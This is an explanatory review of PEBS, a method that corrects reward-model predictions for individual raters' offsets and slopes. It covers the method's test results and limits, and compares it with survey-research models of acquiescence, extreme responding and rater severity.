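Raj first trains one reward model on everybody's preferences, then fits a straight line for each rater, which gives that rater's slope and offset. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each slope and each offset towards the average rater's. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

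ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

and the average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's own estimate. If raters differ a lot and the estimate is precise, ω is close to 1. If raters are much alike or the estimate is poor, ω is close to 0.

Raj estimates τ² at 115.7 for offsets on PRISM's 100-point scale, and the noise in a single rating at 23.5 points. With n ratings, V is about 23.5² / n, or 552 / n. Suppose the average rater gives typical answers a 60, while one rater's ratings average 90.

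| Ratings from this rater | V | ω | Estimate after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 0.51 | 75 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.68 | 80 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.91 | 87 |

Raj tested the method by predicting ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants that the fitting had not used.

| How the reward becomes a predicted rating | Typical error (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Each rater's own line, not shrunk | 23.73 | 7.02% |
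| Shrunk offsets only | about 23.6 | 7.46% |
| Shrunk offsets and slopes | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which still helped when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. So PEBS largely learns each person's average score. This helps predict ratings, but an offset cancels when the same person compares two answers.

Part of what looks like a rater's habit may come from the conversation. When Raj tested on whole conversations that were not used in the fitting, the reduction fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. An offset could also reflect the quality of the answers a person received. The reward model was trained on comparisons, with a penalty that keeps its rewards centred near zero, so its rewards carry little information about whether one person's answers were better overall than another's. As a result, someone who received good answers would look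 lenient. This can't be checked well with these data because there is so little overlap between participants.

PEBS can't improve the ranking of answers, because a positive slope keeps any two rewards in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinking, and that slope was very small. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% both with and without the correction.

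### Where PEBS fails

The method needs at least five ratings from a rater to beat a single line for everyone, and with about three it does worse. Without shrinkage, each rater's line needs about 20 ratings to match the single line. Shrinkage still made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, since pulling everyone towards the average harms some of the raters who really are unusual.

On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, slightly more than on PRISM. But on PluriHarms, using only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse. The gain may therefore not divide between offsets and slopes in other data as it did on PRISM.

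On ratings from real people in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS improved results with all three reward models that Raj tried. Results were mixed in a test on HelpSteer2, where Raj treated the dataset's five scored qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. PEBS cut the error by 42% with Phi-3 but raised it by 171% with Llama 3 8B and by 110% with Yi 1.5 34B. Raj thinks the increases may be connected with the fact that the Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same score to every answer. This would make sense, because a slope fitted to rewards that hardly vary is very unstable.

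The result on MultiPref, a dataset where people compare two answers on a five-step scale, is a bigger concern. Raj derived a formula that predicts the gain from the variances in a pilot sample. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets of ratings, but on MultiPref it predicted a gain of 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the assumption that raters' habits and errors are normally distributed, which doesn't hold when raters choose from a few ordered options. Most reward models train on comparisons, so the MultiPref result is closer to ordinary practice than the results on ratings.

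### Does the correction help a trained model?

A developer benefits little from better rating predictions unless the language model also improves. Raj argues that it can, because training uses the size of reward differences as well as their order. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average but hardly changed for the median pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in comparisons, so the gain should come from those raters' slopes instead.

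Raj also trained a language model on PRISM by reinforcement learning, once with an uncorrected reward and once with PEBS. The model trained with the uncorrected reward collapsed at a distance of 1.0 or more from the starting model, while the PEBS model did not. A judge's reward was 2.16 higher for the PEBS model.

This result may have a simpler explanation than better knowledge of raters. At the optimum, offsets in the reward cancel and a slope acts like a change in β, the penalty on moving away from the starting model. If PEBS made the reward differences smaller, it would have kept the model closer to its starting point, much as a higher β does. That explanation would be weaker if Raj compared the two versions at equal distances from the starting model, which is unclear from the description. A third run with the uncorrected reward and a retuned β would help distinguish the two explanations.

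The largest reported gains come from relabelling. Raj relabelled preference pairs with the choices implied by the corrected reward, then used DPO to train new models on the relabelled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral 7B over seven runs.

The meaning of this result depends on where the test labels came from, which Raj doesn't say. They could be those people's own choices, or they could come from the corrected reward, as the training labels did. In the second case, the result shows only that a model trained to match the corrected reward also matches it on the test pairs.

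The 12.90-point gain looks somewhat suspicious. Raj's reward model matched the choices of people outside its training data on 64.00% of pairs. If Mistral learned from that model's labels and did about as well, a gain that large would mean that ordinary training had reached only about 51%, hardly better than guessing. This is possible, but the gain would be easier to explain if the test pairs had been relabelled.

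Even with human test labels, an improvement might not be due to PEBS. When the slope is positive, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank any two answers judged by one person the same way. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward should therefore give the same training data, so any benefit would come from replacing people's choices with a reward model's rankings.

### Survey models of yes-saying and extreme answers

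The offset in PEBS mixes acquiescence with leniency. Survey researchers separate acquiescence from content with a random intercept model:

answer = item average + intercept_j + loading × trait_j + noise

The intercept is constant for person j across all items. The loading is positive for plain statements and negative for reversed ones. Suppose two people respond to "I make friends easily" and "I prefer to be alone" on a scale from 1 to 5. Both items average 3, and their loadings are 1 and −1. The person who answers 4 and 2 has a trait of 1 and an intercept of 0, while the person who answers 4 and 4 has a trait of 0 and an intercept of 1.

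Without the reversed statement, both people have answered 4 and the model cannot distinguish them. The model therefore needs reversed items, as the balanced averages did. A developer applying it to ratings of AI answers would replace the trait with answer quality and ask raters both plain and reversed questions about that quality.

Reversed items don't always show whether answers reflect acquiescence or two separate beliefs. Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, gave 2,522 Germans four statements about whether they control their own lives. Two expressed control, such as "If I work hard, I will succeed", and two expressed the lack of it, such as "Fate often gets in the way of my plans". A model with a single trait fitted badly. Models with two separate beliefs and with one belief plus a random intercept both fitted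 well, with misfit statistics of 10.58 and 10.62.

Petrowski and colleagues chose the random intercept because it is simpler, and concluded that acquiescence had created the appearance of two beliefs. But a person can sincerely believe in both hard work and fate, and the data don't support either explanation over the other. The same problem arises when raters call an answer both helpful and harmful, since some answers are both.

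Zhang and Wang compared three models of extreme and middle responding on their survey of students. One sorts people into groups, each with its own thresholds. Another splits an answer into a series of decisions: whether to take the middle option, whether to agree or disagree, and whether to do so strongly. The third, which did slightly better overall, gives each person separate scores for content, extreme responding and middle responding. A higher score on any of these makes certain options more likely to be chosen.

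| Option on a 5-point scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extreme responding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle responding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model multiplies each number by the person's score in that row, adds up the column and raises e to the total. Suppose someone would otherwise choose each of the five options 20% of the time. With an extreme-responding score of 1, each end option becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as each of the other three, so this person picks each end 32% of the time and each of the others 12%.

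### Better fit without better scores

Under an ordinary model, students' self-confidence scores correlated at 0.17 with their habit of choosing the ends of the scale on unrelated questions. All three models brought that correlation close to zero, to between −0.03 and 0.04. But the scores became no better at predicting grades. Their correlation with grades was 0.56 before the correction and between 0.53 and 0.55 after.

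Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, found much the same for the random intercept. They simulated questionnaires with half the statements reversed, then made 40% of the respondents answer inconsistently in one of three ways. Because they generated the data, they knew what each person's score would have been without the inconsistent answers.

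| Source of the inconsistent answers | Correlation with clean scores, no intercept | With a random intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness about reversed statements | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Trouble judging statements that don't match one's own view | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Acquiescence | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The random intercept greatly improved the model's fit. On a common fit index where 1 is perfect, the model without the intercept scored as low as 0.51 when careless respondents got half of the items wrong, while the model with it stayed close to 1. But the intercept never made the estimates of people's scores more accurate, and it made them slightly less accurate when respondents were careless.

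Nieto and colleagues then checked this on 329 Chilean students, using their university grades as an outcome that wording couldn't affect. With effort as the predictor, the standardised coefficient was 0.383 without the intercept and 0.374 with it. The differences for conscientiousness and self-esteem were just as small.

The result for acquiescence is less surprising than it seems, because yes-saying already cancels out of a person's total on a balanced questionnaire, leaving a model little to correct. But if someone carelessly answers every reversed statement as though it were a plain one, no model can identify which half of the answers is right.

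The random intercept also absorbed all three kinds of inconsistency about equally well, so a large intercept doesn't show which kind is present. A developer who found large intercepts would still need the obvious cases and repeated questions that separate acquiescence from careless answering before concluding that the raters were yes-sayers.

The correction can therefore help most when the questions are partly balanced, though Kreitchmann and colleagues' questionnaire was apparently too unbalanced for it. Nieto and colleagues simulated only balanced sets, so their results don't show how well the model works on partly balanced ones.

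These studies suggest that fit is a poor way to judge a rater model used in reward modeling. A better test is whether the corrected labels predict something the rater's response style couldn't have influenced, such as which answers people go on to use.

### A style or a strong preference?

Suppose 100 people rate two answers on a 100-point scale. Eighty rate A 5 points higher and twenty rate B 40 points higher, so B leads by 4 points on average. A developer who sees the twenty as extreme responders might rescale everyone's ratings to the same spread. Each person then counts equally, and A wins 80 to 20.

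If the twenty people use the ends of the scale for everything, rescaling their ratings corrects the average. But if answer A mocks their religion, they have good reason to mark it down by 40 points, and rescaling removes the strength of an objection that the other eighty have no reason to share. The ratings of these two answers are identical in both cases, so no rater model can distinguish the two cases from those ratings.

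Ratings of other material can help, because a response style should also appear on unrelated content. If the twenty also give 95s and 5s to recipes and computer code, they probably have a scale habit. If their ratings are spread out only on questions about religion, they probably have strong views about religion. A model could accordingly split a rater's slope in two:

slope of rater j on topic t = style_j × strength of feeling_jt

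This requires many ratings. By Raj's estimates for PRISM, a slope based on ten ratings gets a weight of only 0.32 if the rewards on that topic have a variance of 1, so most of the estimate would come from the average rater. People who feel strongly about every topic would still look like extreme responders.

Raj reports that slopes differ between PRISM raters by far more than measurement noise, and describes these as differences in values. The comparison with noise shows that the differences are real, but not that they reflect values, since response styles also differ between people in real and lasting ways.

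Differences in rater severity raise the same question. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of conversations with AI. Asian raters flagged 39.1% of the conversations they saw, and White raters flagged 28.7%. If the two groups saw comparable conversations, they differed in severity by about 0.47 on the log-odds scale.

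Subtracting that difference gives the two groups the same flagging rate. This correction is right if one group simply flags everything more readily. But if some of the extra flags mark insults that the other raters didn't recognise, it discards the most informative labels in the data. Niu and colleagues also found that bias depended on the content, which a single severity figure for each rater would miss.

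In their simulations, teams of 8 to 10 people from different groups reached a reliability above 70%, compared with 62% for smaller teams from one group. The difference may be due to size rather than diversity, because larger teams are more reliable whoever is in them. If the smaller teams had five members, for example, adding four similar raters should raise their reliability from 62% to about 75%.

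Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch's followers treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the thing being measured, rather than simply adjusting the model until it fits. A rater who is severe on every topic fits the model well, and subtracting a constant is a reasonable correction. If a rater is severe only on jokes about disability, the fit is poor, and the developer should read that rater's labels before correcting them.

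Shrinking carries a milder risk. Suppose someone's true offset is 30 points above the average and PEBS has only six of their ratings. The weight is 0.56, so on average PEBS estimates the offset at about 17 points. If people from smaller groups also tend to have fewer ratings, shrinking moves their views furthest towards the majority's. Raj recommends a separate check on such raters when their opinions matter to the decision.

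*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns several reward functions instead of correcting raters, so it doesn't have to separate response style from preference. For each pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. A view held by a fifth of raters can then be represented by about a fifth of the functions. The method doesn't need rater identities, but without them it can't filter out bad raters. If the votes on a pair split evenly because half of the raters clicked without reading, it preserves that split just as it would a real disagreement.
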